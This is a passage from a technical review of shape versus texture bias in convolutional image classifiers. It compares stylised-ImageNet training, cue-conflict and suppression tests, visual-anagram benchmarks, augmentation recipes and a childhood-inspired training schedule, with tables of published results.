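They measured how well each network classified photographs and how useful it was for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. They built each network into Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, and trained the result for seven epochs on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs with hand-drawn boxes. The score, mAP50, is the average precision over all object classes, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

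Geirhos and colleagues did not report cue-conflict scores for the SIN+IN network or Shape-ResNet in their main comparison. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) reported them in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which compares 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They also tested the networks on stylised pictures sorted into only 16 categories, which is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. In the table, the accuracy and detection figures come from Geirhos and colleagues, and the last two columns come from Gavrikov and Keuper. All figures except the detection score are percentages.

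| Training | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 | Detection (mAP50) | Shape bias | Accuracy on stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN | 76.13 | 92.86 | 70.7 | 21 | 37.12 |
| SIN | 60.18 | 82.62 | 70.6 | 81 | 90.88 |
| SIN+IN | 74.59 | 92.14 | 74.0 | 35 | 91.00 |
| SIN+IN, then IN (Shape-ResNet) | 76.72 | 93.28 | 75.1 | 20 | 45.00 |

Training only on stylised pictures lowers top-1 accuracy, and mixing in photographs recovers most of the loss. Fine-tuning on photographs then takes the network 0.59 points above the ordinary one, or about 295 more correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures.

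Geirhos and colleagues take the gain as a sign that stylised pictures can be useful extra training data, but longer training could also explain it. Shape-ResNet began as an ordinary ResNet-50 and then went through the photographs 105 more times, 45 during joint training and 60 during fine-tuning. The comparison includes no network that received the same extra epochs on photographs alone, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

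The detection gains are larger, at 3.3 points for the SIN+IN network and 4.4 for Shape-ResNet. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a shape-based representation suits detection because the true boxes align with an object's overall shape. If shape bias were the cause, the SIN-trained network should have been the best detector, but it only equalled the ordinary one. Its equal score is still some evidence for their explanation, since it classifies photographs much less accurately. But the best detector of the four, Shape-ResNet, has the lowest shape bias.

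### Returning to photographs

Shape-ResNet has a shape bias of 20% on the cue-conflict test, one percentage point below the ordinary ResNet-50, so no measurable part of the shift toward shape remained after the 60 epochs of fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues obtained nearly the same result. They reported a texture bias of 79.7%, equivalent to a shape bias of 20.3%, for a network they described as fine-tuned on ImageNet. They labelled it "ResNet-SIN+IN", so readers could easily confuse it with the SIN+IN network that had no fine-tuning. They identified the released file they used for the SIN-trained network, but not the one for this network. It was probably Shape-ResNet, because Gavrikov and Keuper measured a shape bias of 20% for Shape-ResNet and 35% for the network without fine-tuning.

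This result undercuts the accuracy claim in the paper's full title, which ends "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". On ImageNet, the only network more accurate than the ordinary one had lost its shape bias. The two networks with a raised shape bias were less accurate on photographs. The robustness claim concerns distorted images and rests on separate evidence.

After fine-tuning, the network kept some of what it had gained from stylised pictures. Shape-ResNet was right on 45% of the 16-category stylised pictures, against 37% for the ordinary network, although the SIN+IN network had reached 91%. It kept a larger share of its gain, about half, on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects, where Gavrikov and Keuper measured 24.1% for the ordinary network, 29.7% for the SIN+IN network and 26.9% for Shape-ResNet. A network can thus keep some skill with unusual pictures while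 classifying cue-conflict images as if it had never been trained on stylised ones.

Even before any fine-tuning, the SIN+IN network also relied on texture despite being able to classify images without it. It classified stylised images as well as the SIN-trained network did, but when texture and shape disagreed, it followed texture about two times out of three. One possible explanation is that training on both sets taught the network to use texture when it looks photographic and contours when the texture looks painted. The textures in cue-conflict images come from photographs, so the network would tend to follow them.

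None of these studies fine-tuned the SIN-trained network, which scored 81%, on photographs. The measured reversal was from 35% to 20%, while the larger difference, between 81% and 35%, is between two networks with different training histories. Both comparisons are consistent with a network returning to texture once texture predicts the label again. Geirhos and colleagues call texture a "shortcut" in this sense, asking why a CNN should learn much else if textures are sufficient.

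### Repeating the procedure on smaller datasets

Brochu applied the SIN recipe to four smaller image datasets. The easiest contains 16,000 photographs of dice with 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 20 faces. The others contain 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, 10,223 of 120 dog breeds and 101,000 of 101 kinds of food. He stylised each dataset with the same AdaIN code and paintings that Geirhos and colleagues used, then trained two small networks, ResNet-34 and SqueezeNet, on the originals, on the stylised copies and on a mixture of both. Both networks started from ImageNet weights, with a new final layer for the new classes.

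The table shows ResNet-34's accuracy, in percent, on pictures held back from training. The figures for dog breeds and food are top-5 accuracy.

| Dataset | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on stylised | Trained on mixture, tested on originals | Trained on mixture, tested on stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 99.94 | 50.65 | 99.97 | 99.76 |
| Cats and dogs | 99.15 | 87.42 | 99.07 | 96.44 |
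| Dog breeds | 94.58 | 34.52 | 92.63 | 75.70 |
| Food | 92.90 | 18.16 | 89.73 | 73.31 |

Mixed training greatly improved accuracy on stylised pictures in every collection. Accuracy on the original pictures hardly changed for dice and for cats and dogs, and it fell by about 2 points for dog breeds and 3 for food. SqueezeNet showed the same pattern, with smaller losses. Brochu concluded that the procedure increases shape bias and robustness without a clear gain in accuracy, and that he had therefore not fully replicated the 2019 results.

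The disagreement over accuracy is smaller than it looks. In 2019 the SIN+IN network also lost accuracy on photographs, by 1.5 points, and the gain appeared only after fine-tuning on photographs. Brochu's mixed training corresponds to the SIN+IN network, but he did not add a fine-tuning stage. His results match the original results for the steps he repeated, but do not test the gain from fine-tuning.

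His evidence for shape bias is weaker, because he inferred it from accuracy on stylised pictures instead of measuring it with cue-conflict images. That inference is risky, since the SIN+IN network of Geirhos and colleagues had 91% accuracy on stylised pictures but a shape bias of only 35%. His evidence for robustness is the same accuracy on stylised pictures, and the mixed networks had been trained on such pictures.

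The dice results give another reason to doubt that accuracy on stylised pictures measures how much a network uses shape. The number of faces defines the class, so shape should be enough to identify a die, and Brochu expected people to be almost perfect at the task. The network trained on original dice fell to 50.65% on stylised ones. It may have relied on the colour or surface of particular dice, or the painted look may have been too unfamiliar. The stylised pictures still contained the necessary information, since mixed training brought accuracy to 99.76%.

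Brochu also tried to push the networks further towards shape with domain-adversarial training, which adds a second classifier that learns to tell original pictures from stylised ones. Training reverses the error signal that flows from this classifier into the rest of the network, so the filters change to make the two kinds of picture harder to tell apart, while the main classifier still has to name the object. The remaining features should be those that stylisation leaves intact, which are mostly contours.

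Compared with mixed training alone, this method raised ResNet-34's accuracy on dog breeds by 1.2 points for original photographs and 1.9 for stylised ones, and its accuracy on food by about 0.6 points for both. It made almost no difference for dice and slightly lowered accuracy for cats and dogs. The network trained only on original photographs was still better on original photographs, by 0.7 points for dog breeds and 2.5 for food. Brochu suggests that texture or colour may be the best cue for some tasks. His dog-breed dataset includes miniature and standard schnauzers, which look practically identical except for their size.

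## What the shape-bias score measures and what it misses

The shape-bias score measures whether a network classifies images by shape or by texture when the two conflict. In ordinary photographs they don't conflict, because a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between preferring a cue and relying on it. A network prefers texture if it classifies by texture when the cues conflict. It relies on texture if it makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures once the texture is removed. For example, a network might call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, because the skin fills the whole picture, and still recognise a photograph of a cat after a filter has smoothed away the fur.

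The distinction matters for both main claims of the 2019 paper, that ordinary CNNs favour texture and that retraining them on stylised images changes which cues they use.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measure how much a network relies on a cue by weakening that cue and recording what share of its original accuracy the network keeps. They break up shape by patch shuffling, which cuts the picture into a grid of squares and puts them back in random order. A 3 by 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide, which can hold a cat's whole head, so shuffling them mainly destroys the overall layout. They call this a loss of global shape. A 6 by 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and also cuts through ears, wheels and handles, which they call a loss of local shape.

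They weaken texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour counts for less the further away it is and the more its colour differs. The hairs in a patch of fur have similar colours, so they blur together. The cat's outline survives because the colours on either side of it usually differ sharply. They remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

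The test set had 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of category names or clicked "not clear". The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and two versions of ResNet-50 kept.

| | Global shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
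|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture. When shuffling broke up local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance.

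Two choices in the set-up affect the size of these numbers. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the total probability. Counting the network's first choice instead raised the figure for local shape from 28% to 36% and the one for texture from 80% to 84%. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, so they probably contained plenty of cues of every kind. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters more than it appeared to in the smaller test, although shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the classes. Shuffling reduced accuracy unusually little for zebras, corn and stone walls.

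The filter does hurt networks that need texture. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, which include stained tissue and skin lesions. Smoothing texture mattered for some of these collections and hardly at all for others. On satellite and aerial images, smoothing caused large losses in all five collections, and shuffling did less harm than on everyday photographs. Fields and residential districts are defined more by their patterns than by their outlines. These results suggest that the features a network relies on depend on the task, and make it less likely that the modest loss on everyday photographs comes merely from a weak filter.

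### What the suppression method cannot settle

Burgert and colleagues concede that their treatments reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shape, texture and colour are too interdependent to isolate perfectly. Smoothed pictures can keep some texture, and shuffled ones keep some shape. The treatments may also add artefacts. They also warn that some modern training recipes resemble the treatments, for instance by blanking out squares, which could make networks trained that way look better than they should.

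Shuffling creates false edges along the seams between squares. To test how much these edges matter, the researchers copied the seams from a shuffled picture onto the intact original, adding the lines without moving anything. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on intact pictures with the lines and 7% on shuffled pictures. The lines alone therefore caused about half of the loss, though part of their effect may come from damaging shape, since they interrupt real contours.

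A further difficulty is that nobody knows how much smoothing is equivalent to a given amount of shuffling. Burgert and colleagues checked each treatment by measuring fine detail for texture and edges for shape. The smoothing filter left 52% of the texture measure, and 6 by 6 shuffling left 18% of the shape measure. These percentages are not on the same scale, so they don't show that shuffling was the harsher treatment. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape measure, although the object remains just as recognisable.

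Jiang and colleagues tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe every picture by a fixed list of measurements of its fine and coarse detail, then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged photographs. Separability, J, is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread of pictures around their own category's average. Their damage index is

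SDI = 1 − J<sub>damaged</sub> / J<sub>clean</sub>

If J fell from 4 to 3, for example, the index would be 0.25. This let them compare treatments that made the categories equally hard to separate. To suppress texture, they used Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour. To disrupt shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the picture without leaving seams. When the two treatments had the same index value, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which reverses the 2025 ranking.

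The matching may not have caused the reversal. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each treatment, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Shuffling breaks up parts such as a cat's ears that distortion leaves whole, so much of the change probably comes from using distortion instead of shuffling. Gaussian blur also damages outlines more than the bilateral filter does. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own treatments, networks, photographs and measurements.

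The disagreement is also partly about words. Under the definition that Geirhos and colleagues used, a texture can contain small shapes. A network that needs intact ears but is little affected by where they sit on the head relies on local shape in the 2025 vocabulary, yet it resembles the BagNets that supported the texture hypothesis. The standard ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy when the global layout was broken up. People lost even less, so this test cannot show that they depend on global shape.

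### Too much texture for networks, too little for people

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so when a picture of a cat is given the texture of elephant skin, that texture covers the wall behind the cat as well as the cat. ResNet-50 averages its responses over all positions before it classifies, so a larger area of texture produces more evidence for the texture category. Burgert and colleagues raise this objection without testing it, but an earlier experiment had already tested it.

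Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, covered the background of each cue-conflict image with a white mask of adjustable opacity. They also borrowed a procedure from research on children, in which each trial used three pictures: a reference, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. A trial counted as a shape choice if the network's features for the reference were closer to those of the shape match. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose shape in about 2% of trials when the background was fully visible, and in slightly more than half when it was white. The original classification procedure gave a very similar pattern.

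Part of this preference for shape may arise because two pictures of the same object overlapped almost pixel for pixel. Even an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights chose shape most of the time. When Tartaglini and colleagues placed the objects at random positions, the scores varied more from network to network, but all stayed above chance.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on images with the backgrounds masked in white and found consistent, substantial increases in shape bias. Masking raised the scores of ordinary networks, without retraining, about as much as training on stylised images raised scores on the standard images. A shape-bias score therefore depends on the test images as well as the network.

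People often cannot identify the texture in cue-conflict images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category of such images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They also agreed with each other more about shape than texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

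Geirhos and colleagues found that people recognised almost all of the texture photographs when they saw them alone, so the difficulty in recognising a texture starts when style transfer applies it to another object. People's 95.9% shape bias may come partly from textures they could not name. The same difficulty could help explain why people told to pick the texture so often picked the shape.

Burgert and colleagues also note that the icons on the 2019 answer screen were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure people towards shape. Their own study used written names instead, but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with them, so the size of this effect is unknown. These doubts about the human score suggest that the gap between people and networks may be smaller than claimed, but they cannot explain why an ordinary ResNet-50 answers with the texture.

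### What a ratio hides

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as if it recognised the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A rise in the score can mean that a network has become better at recognising shapes, or only that it has become worse at recognising textures.

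Kim and colleagues also object to the restricted set of labels. The standard procedure considers only the ImageNet classes that belong to the 16 test categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", its answer becomes "cat", because there is no rabbit category. For the CNNs they tested, this restriction raised the average share of correct shape answers from 4% to 20% and the share of correct texture answers from 21% to 30%.

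REFINED-BIAS replaces images in which shape and texture conflict with images that contain only one of the two cues. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, with 300 photographs of each. To make a shape image, a program cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it takes squares of several sizes from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80 respectively.

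The new metric scores each image by where the network ranks the correct category among all the labels. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. A network that ranked the correct category first, second and fourth on three images would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58.

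The table shows Kim and colleagues' scores for three of the four ResNet-50 networks from 2019. They did not score the fourth, which was trained only on stylised pictures and had a shape bias of 81%.

| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias, restricted labels | Shape bias, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN | 0.563 | 0.568 | 22% | 18% |
| SIN+IN | 0.725 | 0.514 | 37% | 37% |
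| SIN+IN, then IN (Shape-ResNet) | 0.680 | 0.537 | 23% | 20% |

Mixed training improved recognition of outlines by 0.162 and lowered recognition of textures by 0.054, so the increase in shape bias did not come only from getting worse at texture. Shape-ResNet then kept about 70% of the gain in shape sensitivity through 60 epochs of training on photographs alone. It still recognized outlines better than the ordinary network when they were the only cue, but it went back to following texture when both cues were present. This fits the earlier finding that it kept some of its advantage on hand-drawn sketches.

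The table also suggests that restricting the labels matters little for these networks, since it moves their scores by at most four percentage points and leaves their order unchanged. It matters more for some others. One network trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels scored 90% with all labels and 74% with the restricted set.

The new scores have weaknesses too. Shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity come from different categories, so the near-equal values for the ordinary network do not show that it uses the two cues equally. Kim and colleagues also judged their benchmark partly by whether it gave the results they expected, including that training on stylised pictures raises the preference for shape. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence for that effect. When they repeated the comparison on categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the networks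 trained to favour shape no longer showed a statistically significant shift towards it.

### Whether shape means the whole object

A network that ignores texture can score well on the cue-conflict test by using either the arrangement of the whole object or small features that survive a change of style, such as eyes. Doshi and colleagues built a test that a network can pass only if it is sensitive to arrangement. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

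A diffusion model generated the pairs from text prompts. At each step from noise to picture, the model estimates the noise in the canvas with one animal as the target, and the noise in a rearranged copy with the other animal as the target. A program puts the second estimate back in the original order, adds it to the first and uses the sum to update the canvas. The finished picture therefore has to show the first animal as it stands and the second when rearranged.

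The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network identifies both animals. A network that looked only at the pieces would get the same information from both pictures, so it could identify at most one of the animals. With nine animal categories, guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, or 12 of the 72 pairs. The three BagNets, which cannot use the overall arrangement, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the joins between pieces are not enough to identify both animals. The best networks reached 77.8%. One of these was a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. In a transformer, every patch of a picture can exchange information with every other patch.

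Training on stylised pictures greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. The anagrams used for that score resemble simple black paintings on grey, so their unfamiliar surfaces may hold back networks trained on photographs. Networks trained on painted styles should have had an advantage on these images, so their lack of improvement is stronger evidence that stylised training does little for configural shape perception.

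Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, reached a similar result with a different task. They took 2,400 ImageNet pictures and made two scrambled versions of each with the Gram-matrix procedure, which keeps local detail and destroys the layout. The task is to pick the odd one out of the three, which is the intact picture. People were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A network's answer was the image whose final features differed most from those of the other two. The ordinary ResNet-50 was right 69.4% of the time. The SIN-trained network was right only 52.6% of the time, although it had the highest cue-conflict score of all the networks tested.

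This test reads distances between features that the network never had to use in this way, so the low score does not prove that the SIN-trained network classifies without any regard to layout. A second experiment makes the separation between the two skills clearer. Wen and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with added stylised pictures and another to tell intact pictures from scrambled ones:

| Training | Correct on stylised pictures (top-1, %) | Correct on odd-one-out test (%) |
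|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.1 | 69.4 |
| Stylised pictures added | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| Scrambled pictures added as separate classes | 24.9 | 98.6 |

The third network was trained in almost exactly the skill that the odd-one-out test measures, so its high score is unsurprising. The more informative results are that this skill did not help it at all with stylised pictures, and that skill with stylised pictures improved the odd-one-out score by only 4 points.

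Wen and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the network trained on stylised pictures. In a picture of an owl, these clustered around one eye. Doshi and colleagues found that a stylisation-trained ResNet-50 often based its decisions on small patches instead of the whole object. The 2019 BagNet results are compatible with this, because a network could classify stylised pictures using features somewhat larger than a 33-pixel patch, such as a face, and still make little use of how the animal's parts fit together.

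### Where this leaves the two claims

Geirhos and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the critiques of 2025 and 2026. They originally worried that networks may fail on silhouettes and edge drawings merely because such pictures are unfamiliar. The same concern applies to the white outlines of Kim and colleagues, although CNNs named 46% of these correctly on average.

Ordinary CNNs do prefer texture on the 2019 cue-conflict images, whichever labels are allowed. The evidence does not establish that they rely on texture to recognise ordinary photographs, because the cue-conflict test does not measure reliance and the direct tests of reliance disagree. Burgert and colleagues direct much of their argument against an "inherent" bias of the architecture, but there is little to dispute on that point because the 2019 paper itself attributed the bias to the training data.

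The objections to the pictures are much weaker against the claim that retraining changed the network. Background texture, hard-to-name textures and silhouette icons were the same before and after retraining, so they cannot account for the rise in the shape-bias score from 22% to 81%. The anagram and odd-one-out tests do undermine the description of that change as a shift from texture to shape, because the retrained network follows texture less often but is no more sensitive to an object's overall arrangement.

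It is less clear whether retraining also changed what a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues did not test any networks trained on stylised images. Kim and colleagues applied the suppression method to a group of three networks trained to favour shape, including the SIN+IN network and Shape-ResNet, and the results indicated a shift towards texture. They consider this a failure of the method because they expected the opposite. It could also mean that training did not change the networks' reliance as intended, and three networks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

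The one suppression test that clearly favours retraining comes from a different task, labelling every pixel in near-infrared pictures from cars. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) compares how well a network does on pictures with little texture and on pictures with shuffled patches, relative to the average network. Training on fully stylised pictures moved two transformer-based networks clearly towards shape. It had a milder effect on DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, which continued to do relatively well on the shuffled pictures.

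## Which parts of the training recipe set the bias

Researchers have raised networks' shape bias without style-transferred images by using blurred photographs, different labels, other training objectives and language. Comparing these methods helps show where texture bias comes from. The main parts of a training recipe are the labelled pictures, the augmentation (random alterations to each picture during training), the objective (the quantity that training optimizes) and the architecture.

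### Whether shape is harder to learn

Hermann and colleagues first tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. On the Navon letters, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned shape at least as accurately as texture. Both networks could also learn the shape labels on two other sets of images with separate shape and texture labels. One was the cue-conflict set from 2019. The other contained ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog or snow, where the object counted as the shape and the corruption as the texture. Comparing shape with texture is less fair on these two sets because nobody knows how much of either cue a perfect learner could recover. People told to name the texture of cue-conflict images were right only 14.2% of the time.

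An architecture can favour texture if it is restricted enough. BagNet-17, which uses only 17-pixel patches, learned texture better than shape on both the letters and the cue-conflict images. ResNet-50 does not have this restriction, so Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of its texture bias in how it is trained on ImageNet.

### Crops, colour, blur and noise

In standard ImageNet training, the network sees a random crop of each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area and stretched to 224 by 224 pixels. A small crop from a photograph of a cat may contain only fur. Hermann and colleagues trained four networks with random crops and again with a fixed central crop. The central crop raised shape bias in all four, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. It also lowered accuracy in all four, by 5.9 points in ResNet-50, probably because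 random crops give a network more varied pictures.

The next experiments kept the random crops and tested one additional alteration at a time, applied to half of the training pictures. Random noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias most, to 30.7%. Colour distortion raised it to 25.8%, blur to 25.2% and an edge-detecting filter to 24.8%. Quarter-turn rotations left it at 19.4%, and blanking out a square of the picture raised it only to 21.4%. A possible explanation is that noise and blur damage the texture of a cat's fur, while rotating or partly hiding the cat leaves the visible fur intact.

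The effects add up. Each row of the table includes the changes from all the rows above it, and all figures are percentages. "Shape answers" and "texture answers" are shares of all 1,200 cue-conflict images. The last column gives top-1 accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
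| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + alterations to 75% of pictures, not 50% | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + 270 epochs, not 90 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

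Kim and colleagues warn that a shape-bias score can rise merely because a network gets worse at texture. That did not happen here. Shape and texture answers together cover 60.1% of the images in the first row and 61.6% in the last, so shape answers replaced texture answers almost one for one.

The final network mostly classifies by shape, although its training used no paintings. Its shape bias is lower than the SIN-trained network's 81%, and it is far worse at classifying stylised images, with 14.9% top-1 accuracy against 56.2%.

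### The price in accuracy

ImageNet accuracy falls by 5.5 points from the top of the table to the bottom, mostly over the last three changes. Colour distortion, blur and noise together raise shape bias by 16.6 points and lower accuracy by 0.7 points. The last three changes raise shape bias by another 26.1 points and lower accuracy by another 4.8.

The trade-off probably arises because ImageNet's test photographs resemble its training photographs. Fur and feathers predict the label in both, so a network that gives them less weight makes less use of helpful evidence. Larger crops have the further disadvantage of making the training pictures less varied. Stylisation also lowers accuracy. The SIN+IN network has a shape bias of 35% and lost 1.5 points of accuracy, while Hermann and colleagues' colour, blur and noise recipe reached about the same shape bias and lost half as much.

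Shape bias can also conflict with accuracy when the training images stay the same. On a version of ImageNet with 16 broad categories, Hermann and colleagues found that higher learning rates produced more shape bias, but the settings that were best for accuracy were not the best for shape bias. They suggest that higher learning rates add randomness to training, which may act much like noise in the images.

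However, across 16 high-performing ImageNet architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Raising shape bias does not always improve performance on other tests. The last two changes in the table raise it from 48.7% to 62.2%, but accuracy on sketches stays at about 30.5%.

### Labelling a picture for both cues

Losing texture reduces accuracy most on classes that have little else to distinguish them. Li and colleagues found that a network trained to favour shape did well on obelisks and badly on fur coats. One trained to favour texture did well on brain coral and badly on trolleybuses, whose texture varies with the advertisements on their sides. The researchers therefore tried to train a network that uses both cues.

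Each of their pictures blends two photographs, and its label blends the labels of both:

ỹ = γ · y<sub>s</sub> + (1 − γ) · y<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>s</sub> is the label of the photograph that supplied the shape, and y<sub>t</sub> is the label of the one that supplied the texture. With γ = 1, a chimpanzee with lemon skin is labeled a chimpanzee, which teaches the network to ignore texture. With γ = 0, it is labeled a lemon, which teaches the network to ignore shape. Li and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.8. The pictures are made the same way in all three cases, so differences between the resulting networks come from the labels. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between photographs and paintings.

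Li and colleagues trained each network on both ordinary photographs and blended ones, with separate batch normalisation for each kind. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its mean and spread over a batch. In testing, the network uses only the version fitted to ordinary photographs.

For ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy was 76.4% with ordinary training, 76.2% with shape labels and 76.9% with mixed labels. For the deeper ResNet-152, it was 78.6%, 78.6% and 79.8%. Li and colleagues also trained ordinary networks for twice as many epochs, to match the extra pictures. The 2019 comparison of Shape-ResNet lacked this control. The longer training left ResNet-50 at 76.4% and raised ResNet-152 to 79.1%, so it explains less than half of the gain for the larger network and none of it for the smaller one. The exact mixture matters little, as any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 beat ordinary training.

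Mixed labels gave the full benefit of shape labels but only part of the benefit of texture labels. On sketches, accuracy was 23.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 27.9% with shape labels and 28.4% with mixed labels. On photographs of materials, after Li and colleagues retrained the final layer, accuracy was 74.6% for the ordinary network, 79.2% with texture labels and 75.8% with mixed labels.

The mixed-label ResNet-50 also handled corrupted images better than the ordinary network. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs. Its summary score, the mean corruption error, compares a network's errors with those of a reference network, so lower is better. The mixed-label network scored 67.5, compared with 75.0 for the ordinary network and 77.3 for the SIN-trained one. On images with tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead the network, the mixed-label network's accuracy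 was 27.4%, compared with 17.1% for the ordinary network and 5.6% for the SIN-trained one.

### A schedule modelled on childhood

Babies' vision is blurry, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and it improves over years, whereas networks usually train on sharp images from the start. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) turns measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. Each epoch corresponds to an age, and a program blurs the training images and reduces their contrast and colour to match vision at that age.

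For sharpness, the program applies a blur of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is visual acuity as a fraction. For a 224-pixel picture, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and an adult's 20/20 gives 0.3. For colour, the program mixes a greyscale copy with the original and increases the share of the original with age.

To handle contrast, it splits the picture into spatial frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to the finest detail, and deletes every component weaker than a threshold. The threshold is proportional to the strength of the strongest component and to 1 − C, where C is contrast sensitivity, which rises from 0 to 1 with age. As C approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero and the whole picture remains.

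Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the schedule raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest reached 0.90, close to the human score. The trade-off between shape bias and accuracy therefore reappears only when the schedule is fairly strong.

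Of the three changes, contrast raised shape bias the most. Contrast alone raised it from 0.34 to 0.73, while blur alone raised it to 0.41. Blur and colour together gave 0.44, and all three changes gave 0.85. Each figure comes from one trained network. Lu and colleagues explain that strong components mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture. By that account, much of the effect comes from filtering texture out of the training pictures. The order of the ages also matters, since shuffling them produced a weaker shape preference in the middle and later stages of training.

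The schedule also helped on IllusionBench, where stylised training helps little. Each scene in this test has parts that together form a larger shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of scenes, a ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images in 14.3%, and the network with the strongest version of the schedule in 36.2%. This agrees with the anagram results.

### Changing the architecture

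Hermann and colleagues found that architecture affected shape bias less than augmentation did. They tested three CORnet networks, which are designed to resemble the visual areas of a primate's brain. The networks had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, within the range of ordinary CNNs. The network with the highest bias had recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by local attention, in which the content of the picture determines how positions influence one another, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original.

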